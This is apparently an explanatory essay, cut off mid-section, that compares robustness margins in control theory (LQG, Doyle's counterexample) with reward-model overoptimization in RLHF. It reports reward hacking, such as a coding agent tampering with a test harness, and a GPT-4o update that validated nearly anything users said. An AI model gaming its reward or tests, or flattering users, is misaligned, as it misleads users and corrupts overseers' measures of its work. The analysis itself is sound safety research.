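# Does optimizing hard against a learned preference model destroy robustness margins?

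## Stability margins and learned reward models

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers whose mathematical model of the world is wrong. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, partly in response to a 1978 counterexample by John Doyle. A well-known type of optimal controller has a guaranteed tolerance to modeling error, but Doyle showed that the guarantee disappears when the controller acts on an estimate of the system's state. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, also optimizes against an estimate. Developers fit a model to people's judgments of which answers are better, then train the language model to score well on it, and the real quality of the answers can fall while the score rises. How far the resemblance goes depends on what each field means by an error and by tolerance to it. Control engineers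 settled their definitions decades earlier, so it is easier to begin with theirs.

### Feedback and instability

A feedback controller measures the behavior of a physical system (the plant), compares it with a target, and acts on the difference. In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, and the rooms and furnace are the plant. The designer works from a model of the plant, a set of equations that match it well in some conditions and badly in others. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) plot measurements from many hard disk drives against a simple design model. The model fits at low frequencies, but above a certain frequency the drives' responses scatter around it in both strength and delay.

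Feedback can make a system unstable. Heat takes time to reach a thermostat, so a controller that reacts strongly to an outdated reading keeps the furnace running after the room is warm, then leaves it off for too long. If each overcorrection is larger than the last, the temperature swings grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* gives the usual definition of a stable system as one that produces a bounded output in response to any bounded input.

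To see how close a feedback loop is to instability, engineers imagine cutting it open, sending in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and looking at what comes back after one trip through the controller and plant. In a linear system, the returning signal is a sine wave of the same frequency, usually with a different amplitude and a delay. The loop transfer function $L$ represents both changes as one complex number at each frequency. Its magnitude is the amplification, and its angle is the phase, which is the delay as a fraction of a cycle.

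The dangerous value is $L=-1$, where the wave comes back at full size and half a cycle late. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, which flips the returning wave's sign and so shifts it by another half cycle. The wave then lines up exactly with the original, and the oscillation continues with nothing driving it. Algebraically, every closed-loop response has $1+L$ in its denominator, which is zero when $L=-1$.

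### Margins as distance from −1

A margin measures how wrong the model can be before the real loop reaches $-1$. Seiler and colleagues multiply $L$ by a factor $f$ that equals 1 when the model is exactly right. The gain margin is how far $f$ can grow or shrink, as a positive real number, before $1+fL$ equals zero at some frequency. The phase margin is how many degrees $f$ can rotate, with its magnitude fixed at 1, before the same thing happens.

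Their worked example is the loop

$$L(s)=\frac{25}{s^3+10s^2+10s+10},$$

where $s$ stands for $j\omega$ and $j$ is the square root of $-1$. At $\omega=3.16$ radians per second the denominator comes to $-90$, so $L\approx-0.28$, and multiplying the gain by 3.6 would bring it to $-1$. That is the upper gain margin. There is no lower limit, since this loop stays stable however weak the controller gets. At 1.78 radians per second the returning wave has the same size as the one sent in, and it is 29.1 degrees short of being half a cycle late. So the phase margin is 29.1 degrees. By a common rule of thumb, a factor of 2 in gain and 45 degrees in phase, this loop has gain to spare and too little phase.

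But real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that has a 45-degree phase margin and stays stable for gains from 0.2 to 2.1 times the nominal value. Its $L$ still passes so near $-1$ that a small error in both gain and phase makes the loop unstable. They add that controllers designed by hand on graph paper were mostly too simple to have this problem. A computer searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors. The comparison with learned reward models concerns the same kind of failure, in which an optimizer improves the measures of robustness while reducing robustness itself.

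A safer measure is the plain distance from $L$ to $-1$, which is $|1+L|$. Its reciprocal has a name and a second meaning. The sensitivity function

$$S=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. Where $|S|$ is below 1, the feedback helps. Where it is above 1, the plant would be better off with no controller. In the loop above, $L$ comes closest to $-1$ at about 2 radians per second, at a distance of 0.40, so disturbances at that frequency come out about two and a half times larger than they would without control.

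The distance can also be expressed as an error in the model. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of lecture notes, represents the true plant as $(1+\delta)$ times the model, where $\delta$ is a complex number that combines gain and phase error. The loop reaches $-1$ when $\delta=-(1+L)/L$. In the example, the smallest such $\delta$ has size 0.49, which corresponds to 12 percent more gain together with 26 degrees more lag. So a relative error below 49 percent can't destabilize the loop, whatever its mix of gain and phase, provided the error doesn't itself add an instability to the plant. The phase margin alone was a fair guide to this loop's robustness, but the gain margin of 3.6 was a poor one.

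### What a higher gain costs

The textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* has a loop simple enough to follow by hand:

$$L(s)=\frac{k}{s}\cdot\frac{2-s}{2+s}.$$

The second fraction changes the timing of a signal without changing its size, much as a delay would. The designer chooses the gain $k$. Setting $1+L=0$ gives $s^2+(2-k)s+2k=0$. The middle coefficient, $2-k$, is the damping, which reaches zero at $k=2$. The table follows from these formulas.

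| Gain $k$ | A slow disturbance (0.05 rad/s) shrinks to | Largest value of the sensitivity function | Factor by which the gain can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 1.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2.0 | unstable | infinite | 1 |

As $k$ increases down the table, the controller gets better at its job of rejecting slow disturbances, but each increase reduces its tolerance. A designer who looked only at the second column would keep raising $k$ to the edge of instability.

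Part of this trade is unavoidable. For a stable $L$ that falls off fast enough at high frequency (at least two more poles than zeros, in the jargon), Hendrik Bode proved that

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=0.$$

If feedback helps in one frequency range, it must hurt in another. *Multivariable Feedback Control* compares this to sitting on a waterbed. In practice, $L$ has to become small above some frequency, which concentrates the harm below that frequency instead of letting it spread over a range so wide that it would be negligible.

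### Average cost and worst-case cost

A designer who wants a computer to choose the controller has to give it a number to minimize. A traditional choice is a quadratic cost, the squared error added up over time. By Parseval's identity, as the MIT notes explain, the squared error that follows a single sharp kick equals an average over frequencies:

$$\|G\|_2^2=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|G(j\omega)|^2\,d\omega .$$

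Here $G$ is the response from disturbance to error, and $\|G\|_2$ is its H2 norm. The alternative is the H-infinity norm, $\|G\|_\infty=\max_\omega|G(j\omega)|$, the largest amplification at any frequency. Kwakernaak describes H-infinity optimization as minimizing peaks of this kind.

The H2 norm and the peak gain can rank designs differently. Suppose design A leaves the response $0.5/(s^2+0.1s+1)$ and design B leaves $10/(s+10)$. The squared H2 norms are 1.25 for A and 5 for B, so A is four times better on average. But A has a narrow resonance at 1 radian per second, where it multiplies disturbances by 5, while B never multiplies them by more than 1. A is therefore the right choice against broadband noise, but a bad one if something nearby shakes the plant at 1 radian per second.

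For modeling errors, the peak of $|L/(1+L)|$ matters more than its average. The 49 percent tolerance in the earlier example is the reciprocal of that peak. No average of the curve gives a comparable guarantee, because a narrow spike adds little to an average even though modeling errors most easily destabilize the loop there.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In RLHF, developers train a language model, which researchers call the policy and write $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa,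 added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that preference, but not whether the answer won for being correct, careful or longer.

The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

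Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one and $r$ the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73 percent of comparisons, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95 percent. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of them.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. The resulting estimate can be wrong because the network is unable to represent people's preferences or because it has fitted the noise in a limited set of labels. Liu and colleagues also point out that the formula uses one set of preferences for all annotators, who in fact differ in expertise,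 attention and values.

### Optimizing against it

Left to maximize $r$ alone, training would push the policy toward whatever response scores highest, however strange. So developers also charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The charge is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, in units called nats. For each prompt the objective is

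$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach this optimum only approximately.

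If the reward model overrates a response by an amount $e$, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$ compared with a correct score. Suppose all ordinary answers to a prompt have a true value of 0 and a score of 0, but one odd answer has a true value of $-1$ and a mistaken score of $+1$. The reference policy produces the odd answer once in 10,000 tries. At $\beta=1$, the optimized policy produces it about 2.7 times in 10,000, which nobody would notice. At $\beta=0.1$, with the same reward model, the score of $+1$ multiplies the odd answer's odds by $\exp(10)$, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 69 percent. The average score is then $+0.69$ and the average true value is $-0.69$.

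Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimize, and it leaves the policy's weights alone. The developer draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. How far this moves the output distribution has a neat formula, at least when no two responses tie. Replace each response's score by its rank $u$ among all the responses the reference policy might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw $u$ is uniform. For the best of $N$ draws it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

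$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That comes to 0.64 nats for $N=4$, 3.6 for $N=100$ and about 8.0 for $N=8{,}192$. At large $N$, each doubling of the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats, so the number of samples needed grows quickly with distance. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so a good one and a useless one move the policy equally far.

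### Overoptimization and reward hacking

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes overoptimization as optimizing a metric so hard that further optimization becomes ineffective or harmful. In work on reward models, the term usually refers more narrowly to cases where the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms apply directly to reward models. In the first, which they call regressional, a score equals the true value plus some noise, so picking high scores also picks noise that happens to be positive. If value and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. A response that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4, so in this case more optimization never lowers the expected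 true value. True reward turns downward only under the second mechanism, which they call extremal, where the optimizer reaches a region in which the relationship between score and value learned from ordinary cases no longer holds. The odd answer in the example above is of this kind.

Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, from his course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which is easily confused with it. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones, measured by the same metric. An overoptimized policy scores better even on new prompts, but the reward model's score is a flawed measure, so checking it on fresh prompts won't reveal the problem. Lambert's example from production is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later, after the model had started to validate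 nearly anything users told it. Part of its reward came from a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that signal overpowered the primary rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the update, though some expert testers had said that it "felt off".

Reward hacking is a wider term than overoptimization. Liu and colleagues use it for a policy that exploits the mistakes of a learned reward model, but it also covers cheating where no reward is learned, as when a coding agent gets its reward by tampering with the test harness instead of fixing the bug. Lambert describes exploits of graders, test harnesses and tools as the form the problem now takes in large-scale reinforcement learning. The difference matters for a comparison with control theory because the control result concerns an optimizer that acts on an estimate. Its natural counterpart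 is overoptimization of a learned reward. A hand-written test can have flaws, but it isn't estimated from noisy data, so it has no estimation error for a margin to cover.

In the loop with the adjustable gain, each increase in $k$ improved control of slow disturbances but reduced tolerance to errors in the plant model. A developer who lowers $\beta$ or raises $N$ gets a higher score from the reward model, which is also an estimate. Does optimizing harder against it also reduce tolerance to its errors?

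## Why adding an optimal estimator removes the guaranteed margins

In control, harder optimization can widen an optimal controller's tolerance to errors in gain if the controller measures the plant's full state, but it can shrink that tolerance to almost nothing if the controller has to work from an estimate of the state.

### The regulator's guarantee

A linear model of a plant keeps track of a list of numbers called the state, which contains everything about the present that affects the future. For a cart on a track, the state is its position and velocity. With state $x$ and a single control input $u$, the model is $\dot x=Ax+Bu$. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimizes

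$$J=\int_0^\infty \left(x^TQx+r\,u^2\right)dt,$$

where $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target (here $x=0$) and $r$ sets the price of control effort. If the controller can measure all of $x$, the best choice is $u=-Kx$ with $K=B^TP/r$. The matrix $P$ comes from the Riccati equation,

$$A^TP+PA+Q-\tfrac1r PBB^TP=0.$$

The regulator's guaranteed tolerance to modeling error follows from this equation in a few lines, as Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, show for the general case with several inputs. Cut the loop at the plant's input. The loop transfer function is $L=K\varphi$, where $\varphi=(j\omega I-A)^{-1}B$ is the response of the state to a sine wave at the input. Adding and subtracting $j\omega P$ in the Riccati equation gives

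$$(-j\omega I-A^T)P+P(j\omega I-A)+rK^TK=Q.$$

Now multiply by $\varphi^*$ (the conjugate transpose) on the left and by $\varphi$ on the right. The first two terms become $rL$ and its complex conjugate, and the third becomes $r|L|^2$. Dividing by $r$ and adding 1 to both sides leaves

$$|1+L(j\omega)|^2=1+\tfrac1r\,\varphi^*Q\varphi .$$

The last term can't be negative, so $|1+L(j\omega)|\ge 1$ at every frequency, which is Kalman's inequality (1964). $L$ therefore stays at least 1 away from the critical point $-1$ for any plant and any choice of weights.

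Suppose the real loop is $mL$, where the factor $m$ equals 1 if the model is right. The loop can become unstable only if $mL=-1$ at some frequency, or $L=-1/m$. By Kalman's inequality, this can happen only if $|1-1/m|\ge1$, which means the real part of $m$ is at most $1/2$. The loop is stable at $m=1$, so it remains stable for every $m$ with a real part above $1/2$. For a pure gain error, this covers any gain above half the nominal value. For a pure phase error of $\theta$ degrees, the real part of $m$ is $\cos\theta$, which stays above $1/2$ until $\theta$ reaches 60. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the guarantee in this combined form, which also covers errors that mix gain and phase.

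The figure of one half can't be improved, as the one-state plant $\dot x=x+mu$ shows when the cost counts only control effort. The regulator designed for $m=1$ is $u=-2x$, so the real plant follows $\dot x=(1-2m)x$, which is stable exactly when $m$ is above $1/2$.

In plants with several inputs, errors can also affect all the inputs at once. When an aircraft changes speed or altitude, for example, all its control surfaces become more or less effective together. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit P. K. Wong, then a master's student at MIT, with proving in 1975 that the gain guarantee holds in every input channel simultaneously. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the guarantee to phase errors and to some nonlinear ones. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the penalty on control effort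 must have no cross terms between inputs. They construct a two-input regulator with cross terms whose margins can be made arbitrarily small, even though it measures every state. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the same margins for a class of nonlinear optimal regulators, again assuming that the controller measures every state.

Kalman's inequality also means that the sensitivity function never exceeds 1, so feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Bode's integral rules this out for loops whose gain falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequency, but the regulator's loop gain falls off only in proportion to $1/\omega$. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that physical systems always fall off faster, so no real loop can satisfy the inequality at every frequency. The guarantee therefore gives little protection when a designer raises the gain until the loop is active at frequencies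 where the model is poor.

### Estimating the state

Most plants have states that nobody measures. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement. If the sensors provide $y=Cx$ plus noise, the estimate $\hat x$ follows

$$\dot{\hat x}=A\hat x+Bu+H(y-C\hat x).$$

The first two terms are the model's prediction. The third corrects that prediction in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected measurements. The best filter gain $H$ comes from a second Riccati equation, which has the same form as the regulator's but uses noise intensities in place of penalty weights. The larger the random disturbances to the plant are relative to sensor noise, the larger $H$ is, and the more the estimate relies on the measurements rather than the model.

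Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control is the regulator applied to this estimate, $u=-K\hat x$. Its stability is easy to check if the model is exact. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the estimation error. The plant and the filter's copy both receive the same $Bu$, so the control drops out when one equation is subtracted from the other:

$$\dot e=(A-HC)\,e+\text{noise},\qquad \dot x=(A-BK)\,x+BK\,e+\text{noise}.$$

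The error affects the state but is not affected by it, so the combined system is stable whenever the filter and the regulator are each stable separately. This is part of the separation principle. The other part is that a designer can choose $K$ as if the state were measured, choose $H$ without regard to the control problem, and still get the controller with the lowest average cost.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008), LQG is appealing because it always stabilizes the model and a computer can do the work, so the designer can focus on performance. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, add that it handles plants with many inputs and outputs, and that the space program and aircraft designers used it, often with good models. They also list the regulator's margins among the reasons for its popularity.

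The regulator has guaranteed margins, and because the filter's Riccati equation mirrors the regulator's, the filter has a matching guarantee that its errors won't diverge under a similar range of model errors. It was therefore reasonable to expect the margins to carry over when the two are connected. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the regulator's guarantee survives intact at a point inside the controller, before the computed command splits into one copy for the plant and one for the filter. An error at that point changes both copies equally, so the control still drops out of the equation for $e$.

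But a modeling error affects only the plant. If the real plant responds to $mBu$ while the filter still uses $Bu$, the error equation becomes

$$\dot e=(A-HC)\,e+(m-1)Bu+\text{noise}.$$

Because of the model error, the control now disturbs the estimate it depends on. Neither of the separate designs accounted for this feedback path.

By the mid-1970s, some LQG designs had done badly. Safonov and Fan report that in one classified study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They also cite a study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft that recommended pragmatic changes to the theoretical design, and they blame neglect of stability margins in both cases. But the Trident work is weak evidence against estimators in particular. Lehtomaki and colleagues attribute instability in a study for the Trident's automatic depth control to saturation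 of one of the two actuators. A saturated actuator acts like a large loss of gain, and the regulator's guarantee covers a loss of only half the gain, even when every state is measured.

### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 Doyle settled the question with a plant that has two states, one input and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Left alone, both states grow exponentially. The disturbance $w$ is white noise of intensity $\sigma$, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, so a larger $q$ makes control effort relatively cheaper. The regulator and filter problems are exact mirror images here, and both Riccati equations can be solved by hand:

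$$K=f\,\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad H=d\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Start with the regulator alone, measuring both states. With the plant's input gain multiplied by $m$, the closed loop is stable if both roots of

$$s^2+(mf-2)s+1=0$$

have negative real parts, which happens when $m>2/f$. As $f$ is always above 4, the regulator tolerates the loss of more than half its gain, and there is no upper limit. Cheaper control means a larger $f$ and so an even wider range.

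Now add the filter, which still has $m=1$ in its equations. The loop transfer function, cut at the plant's input, is

$$L(s)=\frac{df\,(2s-1)}{(s-1)^2\,\big[s^2+(d+f-2)s+1+df\big]} .$$

Setting $1+mL=0$ and multiplying out gives

$$s^4+(d+f-4)s^3+(df-2d-2f+6)s^2+\big[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big]s+\big[1-(m-1)df\big]=0.$$

If all the roots of such a polynomial have negative real parts, all its coefficients must be positive. The gain error appears only in the last two, so stability requires

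$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

The upper limit is the more restrictive one. Both $d$ and $f$ are above 4, so $df$ is above 16 and the limit is always below 1.0625. A 6.25 percent increase in gain therefore makes the system with this controller unstable for any choice of $q$ and $\sigma$. The limit approaches 1 as $q$ or $\sigma$ grows.

Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability. For the designs in the table, the full test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, gives the same upper limit and a slightly higher lower limit.

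| $q=\sigma$ | $f=d$ | Stable gains, both states measured | Stable gains, state estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4.0 | above 0.50 | 0.924 to 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.2 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | above 0.16 | 0.938 to 1.0067 |
| 10,000 | 102 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

The design change from each row of the table to the next widens the range when the controller measures both states and narrows it when the controller estimates them. At $q=\sigma=100$, the plant would be at the edge of instability if it responded two-thirds of a percent more strongly than the model.

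The sensitivity function also shows this weakness. At zero frequency, $L=-df/(1+df)$, which is $1/(1+df)$ away from $-1$. For $q=\sigma=1$ that distance is 0.053, so feedback amplifies a slow disturbance at the plant's output by a factor of about 19. When both states are measured, $L$ is zero at this frequency, so the distance is 1.

Doyle remarked that designers had often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed more noise as informal ways of making a design less sensitive. In his example, both make it more fragile. This is the closest control result to the worry about reward models, since the designer optimizes for better performance and gets it on the model, but the design tolerates less model error. Part of the loss comes from $\sigma$, which describes the noise assumed in designing the estimator, whereas optimizing harder against a fixed reward model doesn't change how the developer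 trained it. But in Doyle's plant, raising $q$ alone with $\sigma$ fixed brings the upper limit down to 1.

### The direction of the assumed noise

Sigurd Skogestad, who co-wrote *Multivariable Feedback Control*, recomputed the margins numerically and compared them with those of other controllers for the same plant. All the LQR and LQG designs below use $q=1$.

| Controller | Stable gains | Phase margin |
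|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | above 0.471 | 61.8° |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, $\sigma=1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9.0° |
| LQG, noise only at the input, $\sigma=1$ | 0.908 to 1.08 | 9.2° |
| LQG, noise only at the input, $\sigma=10^6$ | 0.517 to 6.05 | 51.1° |
| LQG, noise only at the input, $\sigma=10^{12}$ | 0.474 to 167 | 61.4° |
| PID controller | above 0.333 | 46.1° |

Skogestad found it unusual that the same disturbance $w$ in Doyle's example pushes both states by equal amounts. Designers more often assume a disturbance at the plant's input, which pushes only $x_2$, or separate disturbances for the two states. When Skogestad moved the noise to the input and kept its intensity at 1, the margins were still very poor. Raising the intensity improved them, and at $10^{12}$ they almost matched the regulator's. With Doyle's noise, the same increase to $10^{12}$ cut the upper gain limit to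 about 1.0000002.

The difference comes from the filter gain $H$. An error in $m$ enters the plant through the input, so it affects $x_2$ first. With Doyle's noise, $H$ is always $d$ times $(1,1)$, so the filter corrects both states equally, and raising $\sigma$ only makes the corrections larger. With noise only at the input, raising $\sigma$ shifts most of the correction to $x_2$, where the model error acts. Assuming large input noise therefore roughly accounts for uncertainty about the input gain. Engineers later developed this into a design method called loop transfer recovery.

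So an estimator has to allow for errors like the ones that occur, not just for large errors. Doyle's filter is optimal for the noise it was designed for, and increasing $\sigma$ makes it respond faster to measurements, but neither protects it against a wrong input gain.

The PID controller in the last row is a standard industrial design that acts on the measured error, its integral and its derivative. It uses only $y$, the same measurement as the LQG controllers, and has a phase margin of 46 degrees. So the small margins in Doyle's example aren't inevitable for this plant with one sensor. But the PID controller reacts much faster, so it tolerates only 0.077 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.13 seconds for Doyle's LQG design at $\sigma=1$.

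The regulator itself is also vulnerable to delay. Skogestad found that, with both states measured, raising $q$ from 1 to $10^6$ increased the gain margin but cut the tolerable delay from 0.27 to 0.0016 seconds. A fixed delay produces more phase lag at higher frequencies, and a large $q$ makes the loop active at those frequencies. Even with perfect measurements, harder optimization can reduce tolerance to delay while increasing tolerance to gain changes.

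### How general the problem is

Doyle proved that LQG control lacks the guaranteed margins that LQR has. For any margin, however small, there is a plant and a choice of penalty weights and noise intensities for which the LQG controller fails to achieve it. An LQG design can still be robust, but a designer has to calculate its margins to find out.

Lehtomaki and colleagues call Doyle's example extreme, but they also describe a published single-input LQG design with a phase margin under 10 degrees. They warn that such a controller can look reasonable in plots of its behavior over time, because those plots come from simulating the model. They add that some LQG controllers have better margins than the regulator they are based on.

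MIT OpenCourseWare gives a more physical example, a cart that balances an inverted pendulum while measuring only the cart's position. The LQG controller is stable at the nominal gain but unstable if the gain is slightly higher or lower. This fragility comes mostly from the plant, which has an unstable pole at 5.6 and a zero at 5. For any stabilizing controller, the sensitivity function must equal 0 at the pole and 1 at the zero. By the maximum-modulus principle, its peak must then be at least $(5.6+5)/(5.6-5)$, which is well over 15. The Nyquist plot therefore passes very close to $-1$ with any stabilizing controller. Doyle's plant has no such zero, so it is better evidence about LQG.

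Doyle's plant is unstable without control, but he wrote that stable plants without troublesome zeros can also have arbitrarily small margins under LQG. He said such examples were easy to construct but didn't print one. Skogestad was surprised by the claim and asked him to share some.

Skogestad also asked Doyle whether the problem seldom arises in practice when engineers choose sensible weights. He wrote that LQG is now used almost everywhere as part of model predictive control, which re-solves an optimal control problem at every step. Yet engineers rarely mention the small margins. His suggestion about weights remains a guess, because he didn't survey industrial controllers. He also pointed out that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume perfect measurement of every state, so they don't answer the question.

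An earlier exchange shows how hard it can be to judge robustness from experience. The web page *You are not fair with LQG!* discusses a textbook example in which LQG performs poorly, and credits Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University with a new LQG design that responds well. The plant is stable, though it moves in the wrong direction at first. The page concedes that LQG can work well here and adds that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output. A correction from May 2005 withdraws most of this concession. Lindberg had improved the response to changes in the target, but the feedback part of his controller was identical to the original, so its robustness was as poor as before.

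### When small errors are cheap

The most substantial reply to Doyle comes from research on learning to control unknown plants. The simplest approach, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, is to collect data, fit a model, and design the optimal controller as if the model were exact. A developer who fits a reward model and then trains a policy to maximize its score does much the same thing.

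Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this works very well when the fitted model is accurate enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the error in the model's matrices, $\hat J$ the cost of running the resulting controller on the real plant, and $J_\star$ the lowest cost possible on that plant. Then

$$\hat J-J_\star\le C\,\varepsilon^2$$

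for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends on the plant and the prices. The result is for systems that evolve in discrete time steps, and it covers both LQR and LQG. For LQG, $\varepsilon$ also has to bound the error in the filter gain. If the model error falls by a factor of 10, the bound on the extra cost falls by a factor of 100.

A small error in the model produces a proportionally small error in the controller's gain. The best controller is at a smooth minimum of the cost, so for small errors the extra cost grows with the square of the gain error. For LQR, the proof uses an exact formula in which the extra cost is quadratic in the gain error, multiplied by the size of the state's fluctuations under the controller in use. Those fluctuations grow without limit as that controller approaches instability.

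The one-state plant from earlier shows both effects. Add white noise of intensity 1 to $\dot x=x+mu$, and keep the controller $u=-2x$, designed for $m=1$. Its average cost is $2/(2m-1)$. The best controller for the real plant is $u=-(2/m)x$, with an average cost of $2/m^2$. As a fraction of the best cost, the penalty for using the wrong model is

$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{2m-1}.$$

The penalty is 1.25 percent if the plant has 10 percent less gain than the model, 80 percent if it has 40 percent less, and infinite if it has half the gain. The numerator of the penalty is the square law of Mania, Tu and Recht, and the denominator is the gain margin.

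So the theorem doesn't contradict Doyle's result. Mania and colleagues address that result, explaining that a gain margin holds uniformly over a class of perturbations of varying size. Their own bounds aren't uniform, and the error they allow depends on the particular LQG problem. Their condition for LQG requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than a quantity that falls with the eleventh power of a number measuring the size of the system's matrices and gains. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a controller may well tolerate a larger error. But no version of the theorem could cover errors large enough to make the loop unstable, and in Doyle's plant at $q=\sigma=100$ a gain error of 0.67 percent is enough to do that.

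Mania and colleagues also compare certainty equivalence for LQR with a design by Dean and colleagues that explicitly accounts for model error. The bound on the robust design's extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, so certainty equivalence has the better bound for small errors. It also performed better in Dean and colleagues' experiments. But the robust design is guaranteed to stabilize the plant at much larger errors, so with a moderately wrong model, the designer may have to accept the higher cost to get a controller that stabilizes the plant.

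## What a robustness margin would mean for a reward-trained policy

Calculating a controller's gain margin requires definitions of modeling error and failure. In control theory, the error is a factor on the plant's gain, and failure is instability. Neither definition carries over directly to a language model trained against a reward model, so the comparison depends on which counterparts one chooses.

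### Matching the parts

| LQG control | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Reward model |
| Error in the plant model, such as a wrong input gain | Reward error $e=r-r^*$, the score minus the true reward |
| Price of control effort | KL weight $\beta$ |
| Instability | True reward below the reference policy's |

The third row is the easiest to accept. When control effort is lightly penalized, the controller responds aggressively to its estimate, and the policy responds the same way to the preference model's scores when $\beta$ is small.

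The first two rows fit less well. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state, and the designer already knows the cost function. A reward model estimates something closer to the cost function itself, and the response it scores is fully observed. In LQG control, the problem also starts with a plant that behaves differently from the model, whereas in reward training the estimator itself is wrong.

The last row has a precedent in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The paper starts from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Policies trained without any penalty did so in all five environments. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 in the language-model experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true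 reward, and from −72,600 to −599,000 in a simulator of insulin dosing.

Much of reinforcement learning theory measures a policy against the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a policy can fall well short of the best and still do good. Their threshold for harm is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Because a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm but hasn't caused a catastrophe, they add a scale of severity, which runs from that threshold down to the value of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid-world example, the threshold is about 7.8 and the bottom of the scale is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it. A linear control loop needs no such scale, because once it is unstable, its error keeps growing until something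 saturates or breaks.

### Two margins

Neither of the following terms is standard in control or in machine learning. Both definitions are made for this comparison.

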